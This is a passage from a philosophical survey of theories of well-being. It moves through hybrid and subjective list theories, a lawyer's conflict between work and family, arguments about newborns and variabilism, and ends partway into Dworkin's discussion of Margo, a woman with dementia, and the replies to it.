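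A hybrid theorist might answer that caring less is different from not caring at all. If the Davis concert is better for the Madonna fan, he at least likes some of the music, while Ann finds nothing to like in her job. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes resonance require some minimum engagement, and the theorist would have to say how much is enough and why.

Wall and Sobel keep the Betterness Constraint in cases where nothing of objective value is at stake. If someone likes both Talisker and Lagavulin, two Scotch whiskies, but much prefers the taste of Lagavulin, it would be absurd to tell him that the taste of Talisker is much better for him. The resonance constraint can't explain this, because he likes both.

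They also give resonance several roles other than that of a general condition. Some goods, such as friendship, require it. People who are indifferent to other goods tend to engage with them half-heartedly and so get less out of them. Caring about an objective good can bring a further benefit, as it does for the swimmer who savours her crossing. When the object has no value of its own, as with the taste of a whisky, the whole benefit comes from the person's attitude.

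### Friends and careers

Wall and Sobel (2025) call something a hybrid good if its value for a person comes partly from her warrantless attitudes and partly from its objective features. They discuss both the grass counter and friendship in these terms. To see how friendship might qualify, suppose that Marta has two colleagues who are equally kind, loyal and funny, but she is fond of only one of them. His kindness deserves affection, so her fondness partly responds to something good in him. But the other colleague deserves affection just as much, so merit can't explain why she is fond of only one.

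Broi describes the value of a friend as subjective because nobody is our friend unless we have attitudes such as trust and familiarity towards them. By Wall and Sobel's test, this isn't enough to make the value subjective, since we may trust a friend because she is trustworthy, and then the trust is warranted. The subjective part of her value is whatever remains after we account for everything in her that deserves our affection.

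Warrantless attitudes also matter when people choose between objective goods. Philosophers call two goods *incommensurable* if neither is better than the other and they aren't exactly equal. Medicine and boatbuilding may be like this as careers. If so, a slightly higher salary for doctors would not make medicine the better choice, as it would if the two were exactly equal. Wall and Sobel think that in such cases a person's warrantless preference can make one option better for her. If they are right, Marta's parents could have been correct that medicine is no less worthwhile than boatbuilding and still have pushed her towards the career that was worse for her.

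### Caring about it or its being good

Van Weelden (2017), in *The Disjunctive Hybrid Theory of Prudential Value*, proposes a simpler theory with a similar structure. ("Prudential value" is another term for what adds to well-being.) In effect, Van Weelden replaces the "and" in the formula for joint necessity with "or":

C(x, p) ↔ E(p, x) or O(x)

Here C(x, p) still means that x is a constituent of p's well-being. E(p, x) now means that p cares about x sufficiently and in the right way, and O(x) means that x has the right kind of value independently of anyone's attitudes. Something that meets both conditions also counts. Van Weelden argues for the change on the grounds that existing hybrid theories leave out too much, because in many cases meeting one condition seems to be enough.

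He takes caring to be a matter of desire, so getting what one wants can be a benefit even without pleasure. His formula contains no exception for desires that conflict with objective values, though the words "in the right way" could allow one. Wall and Sobel explicitly limit their claim that warrantless attitudes create benefits to cases without such a conflict. They leave open whether people also benefit from enjoying bad things.

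Van Weelden also has to say whether a person who gets what she wants benefits from the thing itself or from the combination of wanting it and getting it. He chooses the thing itself. The choice matters because, according to Guy Fletcher, the combination of a sensation and a person's liking for it is good for her, and she need not have any further attitude to the combination. If so, the combination is objectively good for her, and these theories are just longer objective lists.

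Wall and Sobel, who also reject this, ask us to imagine a tennis tournament that Roger Federer would win with any doubles partner. It would be silly for the partner to claim half of the credit. Similarly, if we know that someone likes a sensation, we know that having it benefits her, whichever sensation it is, but we can't tell whether she benefits if we know only that she is tasting peppermint. The liking seems to be what makes the sensation good for her. They add that, by Fletcher's reasoning, someone could call even a pure desire theory objective by saying that combinations of desires and their objects are what benefit people.

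The table compares these theories with joint necessity, Hooker's list and Bruckner's desire theory. Each cell shows whether the thing described is good in itself for the person or, for Hooker's list, whether it brings a good on that list. The table assumes that counting grass and knocking down icicles have no objective value, and that neither man is mistaken about what he is doing.

| | Counting grass, with pleasure | Knocking down icicles, wanting to but with no pleasure | Playing the violin well, without caring about it |
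|---|---|---|---|
| Joint necessity | No | No | No |
| Hooker's list | Yes, the pleasure | No | Yes, the achievement |
| Bruckner | Yes, if he can say what he sees in it | Only if he can say what he sees in it | No |
| Robust hybrid | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disjunctive Hybrid Theory | Yes | Yes, if he cares enough and in the right way | Yes |

Bruckner thinks the violinist does not benefit, because he accepts that a person must care about whatever benefits her. The icicle man is the clearest test of whether someone accepts the subjective part of the last two theories, because Hooker agrees with those theories about the other two people.

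### A good life that leaves someone cold

Both the robust hybrid and the Disjunctive Hybrid Theory fit the judgments that caused trouble for joint necessity, that Ajay benefits from his drink and Marta from her discovery. But neither theory guarantees that what is good for a person will engage her. If Ann's job is worthwhile enough, her aunt may be right that it does her some good in itself, even though Ann feels nothing for it.

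One might worry that such benefits could add up, so that someone had a very good life without caring about anything in it. Wall and Sobel respond that a life is good for a person overall only if it is acceptable from both the objective and the subjective point of view, a standard they don't apply to single benefits. Great suffering can ruin a life full of knowledge, friendship and achievement, mainly because of how the life feels to the person living it, not because suffering gets in the way of further achievements. A completely pointless life isn't a good one either, however pleasant. They could therefore agree with Rawls that counting grass is good for the man who loves it, but deny that a life of nothing else would be good for him overall.

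This standard protects people from misery better than from indifference. Wall and Sobel have some sympathy with the idea that a life without enjoyment can't be good, but concede that one can resist it, because enough objective goods might make up for the lack. So they have not ruled out that a Marta who felt neither resentment nor pleasure could have a good life. They could rule it out by requiring some enjoyment in every good life. Resonance would then be a condition on whole lives but not on every benefit in them, which is consistent, just as a diet has to include vitamin C even though many nourishing foods contain none.

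## A person whose values conflict: value fulfilment and subjective lists

The philosopher Valerie Tiberius imagines Bob, who cares most about meaningful work and family life and finds that each takes time from the other. Suppose Bob is a lawyer who wants to become a partner in his firm. Most nights he gets home after his daughter has gone to bed, and last week he missed her ballet recital and felt wretched about it. The dispute over joint necessity won't help him much, because his work and his family are both worthwhile and he cares about both.

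Bob's friend Nina wants to help. She could tell him that families matter more than law firms, but this would be her view, not his. If she only helps him get what he wants most from day to day, she may help him work even longer hours. Several theories that tie well-being to a person's own attitudes offer her a way to criticise Bob's priorities by appealing only to his own attitudes.

### Feeling, motive and judgement

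Tiberius, in *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, starts from a trade-off. If a person's good depends on whatever she happens to want or enjoy, it is hard to see why it is worth aiming at. If it depends on an ideal that has little to do with her psychology, it is hard to see why *she* should aim at it. Railton and others sought a middle way by appealing to what a person would want if she were fully informed. Tiberius also appeals to an ideal, but hers is a life in which Bob does well by what matters to him, which we can describe without imagining a perfectly informed Bob.

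For Tiberius, valuing something combines emotions and motives with a judgement that the thing is relevant to how one's life is going. Someone who values being a parent plans time with her child, feels joy when they are together and disappointment when she misses a recital, and considers how she is doing as a parent when she assesses how her life is going. She may have some of these elements without the others, and then she values being a parent less fully.

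On the value fulfilment theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she fulfils appropriate values over time. A review of Tiberius's book *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment* (2018) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives three conditions for a value to be appropriate. It must suit the person's desires and emotions, she must endorse it on reflection, and she must be able to fulfil it together with her other values over time. Bob's values seem to meet the first two conditions, but he has difficulty with the third.

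Fulfilling a value means meeting its standards while still caring about it. Bob might wrongly believe that he is a good father, so fulfilment takes more than a feeling of success. Winning the partnership is also not enough if he has stopped caring about it by then.

### How Bob might divide his week

Partly because of diminishing returns, Tiberius denies that the theory implies Bob should choose whichever value matters more to him and give up the other. To illustrate with a made-up formula, suppose Bob has 100 hours a week to divide between work (*w* hours) and family (*f* hours), and his fulfilment in each is the square root of the hours he gives it, so each extra hour adds less than the one before.

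| *w* | *f* | Both matter equally: √*w* + √*f* | Work matters twice as much: 2√*w* + √*f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 | 22.4 |
| 64 | 36 | 14.0 | 22.0 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 | 21.2 |

Even if Bob cares twice as much about work as about his family, he does better by giving his family a fifth of his hours than by giving them none. The formula also leaves out Tiberius's point that the two values support each other. Without close relationships, Bob's health would probably suffer, and so would his work. Tiberius would give no weight to the difference between 14.0 and 14.1, because she thinks that fulfilment comes in large units and that several quite different lives may be about equally good for him.

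But this result depends on the square roots. If the firm promotes only people who work 80 hours a week and Bob works 64, he will miss the partnership and still see little of his daughter. Compromise can be the worst choice when a goal is all-or-nothing, and Nina will have to ask whether Bob could value his work in some other way.

### Criticism from a friend

Nina can do this without telling Bob what to care about. A review of Tiberius's book on the website Riding the Dragon quotes a passage in which friends help by "illuminating conflicts in a friend's system of values", suggesting better ways to pursue those values, and helping to envision a life that fulfils them. Nina might point out that Bob talks about partnership as a way to do more interesting cases, and that a smaller firm would let him do them now.

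She can also suggest that he change what counts as success. In an interview with the University of Minnesota Alumni Association, Tiberius gives the example of someone who values music and thinks that fulfilling this value means playing at a high level. If she can no longer play that well, she might do better to change her standards, perhaps towards appreciating other people's performances.

This advice needs a limit, or Bob could solve his problem by deciding that a good father only has to turn up for Sunday lunch. Tiberius can reply that a person can't set these standards however he likes, because there are better and worse ways to respond to a child, given what a child is. Bob would also have to keep believing that the lower standard captures what matters to him, and his misery about the recital suggests that he wouldn't.

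Tiberius is wary of advisers who start from a list of goods. In *Helping Friends* (2014), a post on the Practical Ethics blog, she warns that people may find advice condescending if it rests on values unconnected with their desires. Her own approach has a related risk, since Nina could mistake her own idea of Bob's best self for Bob's. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that Tiberius discusses how hard it is to know enough about a friend and to deal with a friend's mistakes, but adds that these problems arise for any theory of well-being. This seems right, but the problems are worse for a theory that depends on each person's own system of values than for one that gives everybody the same list.

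### Identifying with what one wants

Raibley (2010), in *Well-Being and the Priority of Values*, also bases well-being on values, but doesn't think valuing requires a judgement of merit. Someone can value completing a marathon without any view about whether marathons are objectively worthwhile. On his account, a person values something if she has a favouring attitude towards it and stably identifies with that attitude. She experiences the attitude as her own, approves of it without inner conflict, and treats it as a reason for what she does. A smoker who wishes she didn't crave cigarettes therefore doesn't value them, and a diner doesn't value getting ketchup merely because it is what she most wants at the moment.

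This lets Nina ask whether Bob, when he answers emails at midnight, sees the urge as part of who he wants to be. Tiberius's theory also allows this question but makes it less central. If Bob regards the urge as a compulsion he would like to lose, his ambition may be less of a value than his behaviour suggests.

Raibley holds that well-being consists in flourishing as an agent. The model agent has values, realises them through her own activity, and has the health and state of mind that dispose her to keep succeeding. A person does well to the extent that she resembles this model. Conflict between values threatens her well-being because it makes her commitments less stable and her plans more likely to fail. Raibley also thinks that if two people accomplish the same amount, but one finds life joyous and the other finds it a hard slog, the first is better off.

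Most people would say that good health is useful to Bob because it helps him with other things. Raibley thinks it is also good for him in itself, since it is part of his disposition to succeed. But if two people realise all their values, and only one could have coped with a disaster that never happens, it isn't obvious that she has the better life. Cheerfulness is plausibly good in itself, but this seems to be because of how it feels, not because it makes a person's success more secure.

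The wider definition does help with self-sacrifice. Suppose Bob takes a duller job near home for his daughter's sake. If she is what he values most, a theory based on values seems to imply that he has done what is best for himself. Tiberius discusses Dahlia, who gives all her time and money to fighting climate change, and says that she sacrifices long-term fulfilment for what she values most at the moment. Tiberius's reviewer objects that if Dahlia has weighed all her values properly, she has acted in her own interest, and if she hasn't, she has been irrational, which isn't the same as making a sacrifice. Raibley can say that a parent who takes a second job to pay for a child's schooling makes a sacrifice if it damages her health or happiness, or prevents her from pursuing other things she cares about more. By the same reasoning, if the dull job makes Bob unhappy, he has given up some of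 his own good, however much he approves of the decision.

### Judgement without feeling

On Dorsey's view, Bob's good depends entirely on what he would believe, under the right conditions, to be good for him. Kelley explains that Dorsey imposes two conditions. First, Bob's beliefs about his own good must be coherent. If he believes that being a partner would be good for him, but doesn't believe that any of the things partners do all day would be, he has to revise something. Second, he must have fully considered what the thing might be like. If he wants the partnership because he thinks partners go home at five, his belief that it would be good for him counts only if it would survive his learning the truth.

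Nina can use both conditions by asking Bob what he expects to do on an ordinary Tuesday as a partner and whether he thinks doing it would be good for him. Dorsey ties a person's good to her values rather than to everything she wants because of cases like a recovering addict who wants a drug without valuing it. He thinks it would be alienating to tell the addict that taking the drug is good for her.

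Kelley's welfare nihilists are the main problem for Dorsey's view. Felicity, a philosopher, becomes convinced in graduate school that nothing is good or bad for anyone. She goes on to have a happy marriage, children who love her, good friends and a successful career, and dies painlessly at 85. Mallory reaches the same conclusion in the same way, but spends the rest of her life in a secret prison, where her captors torture her every day. Neither woman's beliefs are incoherent, and we can suppose that each has considered every possibility. Dorsey's view then implies that nothing after graduate school benefits Felicity and, if we extend the view to harm in the obvious way, that nothing harms Mallory. Their later lives would be equally good for them. But anyone choosing between these futures for her own sake would prefer Felicity's.

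A defender of Dorsey might doubt that Felicity really believes what she says. In *Theory without Theories*, an article on teaching medical ethics, Hawkins (2021) similarly doubts that most students who claim there are no facts about what is good for people mean it, because they wouldn't make an important decision in their own lives by flipping a coin. Felicity presumably didn't choose her husband that way. But she could have married him because she loved him, without any belief about whether the marriage would be good for her, so she could well be sincere.

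Felicity is also a problem for Tiberius, who says that a person must see her values as making her life go well. Tiberius could count love for one's children as a value even without that judgement, since she allows that values can be incomplete. Raibley has less trouble, because Felicity can identify with her love for her children whatever she believes about well-being.

### Feeling without judgement

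Pallies takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks the grass counter's pleasure makes counting grass good for him. He argues that an attitude can make a thing good for someone only if it disposes them to take pleasure in it, and bad for them only if it disposes them to take displeasure in it. He tests this with the case of Eva, whose parents taught her to prefer walking in the park to walking in the city streets. As an adult she values her walks in the park and believes they are good for her, but she takes no pleasure in them before, during or after. Pallies thinks she would lose nothing if she gradually stopped believing that they are good for her.

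Bob's ambition may have a similar origin. If his father always told him that partners are the people who have made it, and the prospect has never given him any pleasure, then on this view his attitude to becoming a partner would not make it good for him, however sincerely he endorses it. Tiberius could largely agree, since she doubts that people really value things in which they have no emotional investment. Dorsey and Raibley both allow that a person can make the relevant evaluations without feeling pleasure.

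Pallies also separates two things that the word "want" covers. Three violinists play at a party, too absorbed to notice whether anyone is listening. One would be thrilled to have an audience but doesn't expect it, one takes an audience for granted and would hate to be ignored, and one only wants her fee. The first two prefer having the guests' attention, but having it is very good for the first, while lacking it is very bad for the second.

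Bob might take success at work for granted and dread failure, while every evening with his daughter delights him. His preference for work could then be stronger than his preference for being at home, even though another promotion would do him little positive good. Nina could point this out. It wouldn't settle what he should do, because the failure he dreads would also be bad for him, but it would tell him something about his ambition that is hard to see because the ambition is so strong.

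The main challenge for Pallies is David Chalmers's Vulcans, creatures who are conscious but feel nothing pleasant or unpleasant. Chalmers thinks they could still want to advance science or help others. Pallies replies that pursuing a goal isn't enough to make it matter to them, and asks what experience could do so if it isn't pleasant or unpleasant. Still, a Vulcan who completes her life's research seems better off than one who loses it in a fire. Pallies can accept this if achievement is good for people whatever their attitudes, because his account covers only the subjective part of well-being and leaves room for an objective part.

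### More than one subjective good

Each theory so far holds that only one attitude matters. Lin (2016) points out in *The Subjective List Theory of Well-Being* that a subjectivist can accept several basic goods, provided that each involves a favouring attitude. Such a theory is pluralist, like Hooker's, but unlike Hooker's it does not count knowledge as good for a person who is indifferent to it.

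Lin's version, disjunctive desire satisfactionism, combines two desire theories. On the first, a person benefits when something she wants is the case. On the second, which Raibley attributes to Heathwood, she benefits when she wants something and believes that it is the case. Suppose Bob is delighted because he thinks his daughter has forgiven him, when in fact she hasn't. If only true satisfaction counts, his delight doesn't benefit him, and if only belief counts, he loses nothing by being wrong. Both conclusions are hard to believe. If both goods count, he gains something from his delight but would gain more if she had forgiven him.

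Lin thinks any subjectivist should find this attractive, although he argues elsewhere that subjectivism is false, using the case of newborn babies. Under the theory, Nina has little basis for criticising Bob's desires, except that some of them prevent him from satisfying others. A longer list could include enjoyment, fulfilled values and satisfied desires as separate goods, but then Nina would need to know how much each one counts.

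### When a person's judgement is distorted

Hawkins's two-part theory, discussed earlier with the Madonna concert, addresses one kind of conflict by setting aside Bob's informed preferences when a very low mood distorts his judgement. Suppose after three years of 80-hour weeks Bob is depressed and says his family would be better off without him. On this theory, his preference for staying at the office then carries little weight, and a life in which he felt better would be better for him, even if he can't now see the point of it.

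It is hard to tell when a low mood distorts judgement and when it reveals something. Bob's wretchedness about the recital seems to show him clearly what he cares about. Depression, by contrast, convinces people that nothing is worth doing, and one sign of distortion is that the gloom spreads to things unrelated to its cause. If Nina's case falls between these two, she may not be able to tell whether her mood is distorting her judgement.

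Hawkins objects to medical ethicists who assume that helping patients choose well is the same as helping them get what they value. Some patients get what they most want and are worse off for it, even from their own perspective. Hawkins thinks a doctor may try to persuade a patient, respectfully and with good reasons, to change his mind for his own good, so long as the patient has the final choice. Nina may presumably try to persuade Bob in the same way.

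### Does "appropriate" bring objective value back?

All of these theories let Nina say something about Bob's conflict. They are less helpful if Bob has stopped caring about his family, enjoys his work, and has no other interests. The table shows what she could say against his values in that case.

| | Grounds for criticising a Bob who cares only about work |
|---|---|
| Tiberius | It doesn't suit his emotions, he wouldn't endorse it on reflection, or it will defeat itself, for instance by ruining his health |
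| Raibley | He doesn't really identify with it, or it is damaging his health or mood |
| Dorsey | He hasn't considered what the work is like, or his beliefs about his good conflict |
| Lin | He would satisfy more desires, or believe that he had, by living differently |
| Hawkins | He would prefer another life if he were informed, or a very low mood has distorted his judgement |
| Pallies | None, if he enjoys it, unless there are also objective goods |
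| Hooker's list | He is missing friendship, which is good for him whatever he thinks |

Theories that count only informed desires may rely on an unstated list of things worth wanting, a worry Woodard describes as being about "closet objectivism". Tiberius's word "appropriate" raises the same worry, because people often call a value inappropriate when they merely disapprove of it.

Tiberius's three conditions don't obviously depend on what is worth wanting. Whether ambition suits Bob's emotions and whether he endorses it on reflection are facts about his psychology. Whether he can pursue it along with his other values depends on things like the number of hours in a day. We can also explain why these conditions matter without appealing to worth, since Bob is more likely to succeed at what he already cares about if his values don't undermine one another. Tiberius applies this reasoning to anorexia.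 The pursuit of thinness conflicts with the person's health and may end her life, which would prevent her from fulfilling any of her values.

The theory's awkward results also suggest that Tiberius does not secretly rely on a list of worthwhile things. According to her reviewer, she concedes that under certain conditions the grass counter's life could go well for him, and so could the life of a slave who has come to value her slavery. She would hardly need to concede this if she relied on such a list. Raibley accepts a similar result. If a drug made a person stably identify with her desire for more of it, his theory implies that the injections could benefit her, and he thinks every subjective theory has some implication of this kind.

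Nina could still end up relying on objective value when she compares fulfilments. She may decide that an evening with a child fulfils Bob more than a won case because she thinks it is worth more. To avoid this, she has to go by the place each value has in Bob's life, which she can learn by asking him and watching what he does. She runs the same risk if she tells a contented workaholic that he should have more values. She can give him a reason he can accept if his career might end suddenly and leave him with nothing. If that is unlikely, her advice seems to assume that a varied life is better in itself.

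A more serious problem for Tiberius is the person whose depression has left her valuing nothing. Tiberius says that this person's life goes badly, but the reviewer points out that a theory on which well-being depends on a person's values seems unable to explain why, since she has no values to fall short of. Hawkins can explain it, since on her theory a very low mood counts against a life whatever the person values. The reviewer suggests that people have a basic emotional need to care about something, and that this person's need is unmet. If Tiberius accepts this, she has to admit that having something to care about is good for people whether or not they value it.

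## A newborn and a woman with dementia: benefit without endorsement

The depressed person who values nothing presumably valued something once, but a newborn never has. He has no projects, no picture of his life as a whole and no beliefs about what is good for him. Yet a baby who has just had his milk and is lying warm and awake on his father's chest seems to be doing very well.

### The argument from newborns

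In *Against Welfare Subjectivism* (2017), Lin proposes to test theories of well-being on newborns, including theories that their authors intend only for adults. The basic argument has five steps:

1. Some things are good for a newborn in themselves, such as the pleasure of being held.
2. On the theory in question, a thing is good for someone only if he takes a certain attitude to it, such as valuing it or judging it good for him.
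3. A newborn can't take that attitude to anything.
4. So the theory implies that nothing is good for a newborn in itself.
5. So the theory is false of newborns.

Parents who know that their baby will live for only three weeks still try to make those weeks pleasant for him, and they don't seem confused in doing so. This counts against the objection to step 1 that milk and cuddles are good for a baby only because they help him grow up healthy.

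A philosopher who thinks that things must be valued to benefit someone can instead accept the conclusion and say that her theory is only about adults. In *Sophisticated Theories of Welfare*, Lin thinks this is the best way to understand such theories, but argues that they are false of adults as well. He calls a theory sophisticated if it implies that nothing can be good for a being that lacks fairly advanced mental abilities. A sophisticated theory can have a single element, as does the view that only valued things are good for people, and a theory with a long list of goods is simple if the list includes pleasure or satisfied desire. Lin counts Bruckner, Dorsey, Rosati and Tiberius among the defenders of sophisticated theories, along with Wayne Sumner, who ties well-being to a person's informed and autonomous satisfaction with her own life.

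Lin then imagines a newborn called Baby, who will grow into a typical adult:

1. Suppose that a sophisticated theory is true of typical adults but not of newborns.
2. The theory must then become true of Baby at some point, presumably when he acquires the abilities it requires.
3. Until then his life goes very well, because it contains a lot of pleasure and hardly any pain. Afterwards it contains just as much pleasure and just as little pain.
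4. For a while he doesn't use his new abilities, so he values nothing.
5. The theory implies that during this time nothing is good for him, and that his well-being has dropped from very high to zero at best.
6. It is implausible that merely acquiring an ability could do this to him.
7. So the theory isn't true of typical adults either.

Part of the problem remains even if children learn to value things by valuing them, so that no child has the ability without using it. Suppose the first thing Baby values is a toy rabbit. On a theory that counts only what a person values, the rabbit is now good for him, but his bath and his father's singing are no longer good for him in themselves, though they delight him as they did last week.

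Kagan's hybrid theory survives the argument, provided that enjoying a good thing doesn't require believing it to be good. Darwall's doesn't, because it requires appreciating a thing's worth, which a baby can't do. Raz allows for bodily needs, so he can explain why milk is good for Baby more easily than why singing is.

### One theory for every being

The argument about Baby grants that different theories of well-being might be true of different beings, a view called variabilism. In *Welfare Invariabilism* (2018), Lin also rejects this view in favor of invariabilism, which holds that the same theory is true of every being whose life can go well or badly. If invariabilism is true, we don't need to follow Baby into childhood, because a theory that is false of newborns is false of everyone.

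Invariabilism is compatible with the fact that chasing a ball is good for a dog and reading novels isn't. A hedonist, for example, can say that the dog enjoys chasing the ball and gets no pleasure from the novel. The variabilist makes the stronger claim that what makes things good for a dog differs at the most basic level from what makes them good for its owner, and Lin finds it hard to see what could explain such a difference. Fanciullo adds that we don't seem to mean something radically different when we say that happiness is good for an infant and that it is good for us.

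In *Philosopher Spotlight*, Lin (2021) is sympathetic to an objective list theory. He thinks there are several basic goods and that at least one of them has no essential tie to a person's favouring attitudes, though another is probably something like satisfied desire or achieved goals. Such a list can apply to everyone even if some beings can't have everything on it.

If knowledge and achievement are goods for everyone, an adult with a severe cognitive impairment, who can have little of either, will tend to be worse off than an equally happy adult without the impairment. Few people mind drawing this conclusion about a dog, but it sounds insulting when applied to a person, even though it gives nobody a reason to care less about that person. Hedonists avoid the conclusion because they think only happiness matters to well-being, but they then have to say that knowledge never benefits anyone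 in itself.

### Too simple for adults or too demanding for babies

Subjectivists can't simply stop requiring sophisticated attitudes, because they introduced that requirement to deal with desires that are hasty, ill-informed or as odd as the icicle man's. The requirement makes their theories more plausible about adults but less plausible about babies, so whichever attitude a subjectivist picks seems to give the wrong result for some people.

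Davies (2020), in *(Draft) In defence of welfare subjectivism*, describes a different reason to adopt a more sophisticated theory, Ben Bradley's Paradox Problem. Suppose a woman wants above all for her life to go badly. If it is going badly, she is getting what she most wants, so on a desire theory it is going well. But if it is going well, she isn't getting what she most wants, so it is going badly. The theory may not determine how well her life is going. A theory based on judgements handles this case better, presumably because nobody can coherently judge that it is good for her that her life goes badly.

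This dilemma is worst for pure subjectivists, who can appeal only to attitudes. A hybrid theorist can require only simple liking and let the objective condition rule out the icicles. Fanciullo's engagement constraint is weak enough for this, since it requires only some positive feeling. He suggests that any being whose life can go well can also find something attractive, and this seems true of babies, dogs, and adults with severe impairments who light up at a familiar voice.

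But the objective condition can also exclude people. Suppose that a woman with a profound impairment spends contented hours watching patches of light move across a wall. Nobody thinks this is an excellent activity. If joint necessity is true, and light on a wall isn't worth enjoying, those hours do her no good, and she is excluded as Baby was by the sophisticated theories. Adams could say that she is enjoying healthy life, or perhaps that the light is beautiful. It seems better to give up joint necessity and accept that her pleasure is good for her by itself, as Ajay's is for him when he savours his drink. The question mattered little in Ajay's case, but such pleasures may be most of what makes her life good.

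### Attitudes the child will have, or would have

A subjectivist might still require the demanding attitude but look for it elsewhere. Perhaps being held is good for a baby because he will one day be glad that his parents held him.

The baby who lives for three weeks will never look back and be glad of anything, and neither will a dog or an adult whose impairment is lifelong. Even for a child who grows up, the proposal makes the value of his infancy depend on opinions he happens to form decades later. Disgruntled Dick, the colonel who thinks love is worthless, might look back with contempt on a mother who sang to him, but it is hard to believe that his contempt would make her singing worthless to him as a baby.

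We could ask instead what the baby would want if he were rational and well informed. If this means imagining him with an adult's mind, he would probably not want to lie on anyone's chest drinking milk. Railton's version avoids this problem because the idealised adult chooses for the actual baby, and would surely want him to be held. But the adult would want this *because* the baby enjoys it, so the pleasure seems to be good for the baby independently of the adult's approval.

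The same goes for adults with severe impairments, but imagining them without their impairments also risks misleading us about what they need. A woman imagined without her impairment would have different tastes and ambitions, and might think a day spent listening to the same three songs was wasted. The real woman's carers would be wrong to plan around those ambitions. It is not clear that we can even imagine a fully informed and rational dog.

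### Different theories for different beings

Several philosophers accept variabilism or something close to it. Bruckner (2021), in *Human and Animal Well-Being*, develops a desire theory for animals to accompany his reason-giving theory for humans. On the desire theory, a dog that wants a bone benefits from getting it without having to give a reason for wanting it. Bruckner also replies to Lin's objections, both to using different theories for different subjects and to requiring a sophisticated ability such as giving reasons.

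If a theory applies its human account of well-being to everyone who is biologically human, an adult who will never be able to give reasons can't benefit at all. If it assigns accounts by ability instead, she comes under its account for animals. That is the right result, though it may sound degrading, because it means that getting what she wants is good for her.

Yelle (2014), in *Alienation, Deprivation, and the Well-being of Persons*, limits his theory to persons, meaning beings with certain abilities to think and choose, including those that make up autonomy. He wants to respect the resonance idea and also explain deprivation, in which someone misses out even if she doesn't feel it. On the account of valuing he takes from Samuel Scheffler, to value something is to believe that it is good, to be liable to feel various emotions about it, to experience these emotions as deserved, and to treat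 considerations about it as reasons for acting. Of these, a baby has at most some of the emotions.

Yelle claims only that our well-being depends *in part* on what is good for us as persons, which leaves room for a reply to Lin. If pleasure belongs to a part of well-being that doesn't depend on being a person, Baby's pleasures still count after he becomes a person and his values add something new, so his well-being never collapses. But then we need only one theory, not far from Lin's, on which pleasure is good for everyone who can feel it and fulfilled values are good for everyone who has values.

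According to Davies's Disjunctive Subjectivism, a being's well-being depends on its judgements about what is good for it, or on its desires if it can't make such judgements. This covers babies and dogs, and Davies defends it against Lin's objections and the charge of being ad hoc. It still seems to have trouble with Felicity, the happily married nihilist. She can make judgements about her own good, so her desires don't count, and she judges that nothing is good for her, so the theory seems to imply that nothing is. Davies could let desires determine well-being whenever a person makes no judgements, not only when she can't. But then a single stray judgement, like Baby's attachment to his rabbit, would stop all her desires from counting.

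A similar suggestion is that the attitude that matters for each being is the most sophisticated kind it can have. This might be satisfaction with her life for a typical adult, and pleasure for a newborn. A toddler who is learning her numbers and loves to count blades of grass would then benefit from counting, while Rawls's mathematician would benefit only if counting had a place in his plan for his life. The suggestion is ingenious because it applies one rule to everyone, and so avoids Lin's objection to having several theories. But it implies that an adult's pleasures, as such, contribute nothing to her well-being, and Baby's pleasures still lose their value as he grows up. The obvious repair is to let simpler attitudes continue to matter to some extent.

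How much simple preferences count also matters when we compare different beings. *Desire theories of welfare and nonhuman animals*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that if reflective preferences always take priority over simple ones, we may as well ignore beings that can't reflect. An adult's considered wish for a neater lawn would outweigh a dog's desperation to get out of a hot car. The post suggests letting a strong simple preference outweigh a weak reflective one.

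The table shows which of the main proposals allow that being held or stroked, which all three beings enjoy, is good for them in itself.

| | A baby who lives for three weeks | A dog | An adult with a lifelong, profound cognitive impairment |
|---|---|---|---|
| She must value it now | No | No | Probably not |
| She must have some positive feeling | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She must later be glad of it | No | No | No |
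| She must be such that she would want it with a rational adult's mind | Only if the imagined adult wants it for the baby | Hard to make sense of | Only if the imagined woman wants it for the actual one |
| Bruckner: separate desire theories for humans and animals | Not if the human theory applies | Yes, if it wants it | Not if the human theory applies |
| Davies: judgements, or desires for those who can't judge | Yes, if he wants it | Yes, if it wants it | Yes, if she wants it |
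| Her most sophisticated kind of attitude | Yes | Yes | Yes, if liking is the most she can manage |

### Margo

All these cases concern beings that have never had values. Thomas Nagel, by contrast, imagined an intelligent adult whose brain injury reduces him to the mental condition of a contented infant. Most people think something terrible has happened to him, even if he is as happy as Baby. An invariabilist can agree, because the man is far worse off than he would have been without the injury, but it still seems odd to add that he is now doing very well.

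Dementia produces a similar change slowly, and carers have to make decisions throughout. In 1991 a medical student, Andrew Firlik, described a woman in her fifties called Margo who had Alzheimer's disease. She read mysteries, though her place in the book jumped about from day to day. In her art class she painted much the same picture every time. She loved peanut butter and jelly sandwiches, and Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had known.

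The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin also denied that we can improve someone's life by forcing benefits on her that she rejects. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), he discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's, and asks us to suppose that years earlier she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed the disease. We can add that she signed it because she had always prized her independence. She now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

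Dworkin distinguishes two kinds of interest. Experiential interests concern the quality of our experiences, such as enjoying a good meal or a walk in the woods. Critical interests concern what we think makes a life good as a whole, such as being close to our children or doing worthwhile work. Someone who stops enjoying walks has usually made no mistake, but someone who stops caring about her children has lost something she had reason to care about. Dworkin thinks Margo still has both kinds of interest. She can't form new views about her life as a whole, but the views she formed earlier still bear on whether that life goes well, much as a person's will still matters when she is unconscious.

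He concludes that following the document respects Margo's autonomy and serves her critical interests, even though she is happy now. He allows that we may have other reasons to save her, since we might find it unforgivable to let a person die who is so plainly enjoying her life. But he thinks treating her would still go against her autonomy.

### Objections from Dresser and Jaworska

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that many people don't think of their lives as stories that must end in character, and may care more about their future comfort than about consistency. People who sign advance directives also tend to know little about what living with dementia is like. A competent patient who refuses a treatment can change her mind as she learns more, but Margo can't revise her refusal when she finds that she likes her life. Dresser also asks whether someone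 whose memories and character have changed so much is the same person who signed. On Yelle's view, persons and human beings have different conditions for continuing to exist, so the human being might survive when the person doesn't.

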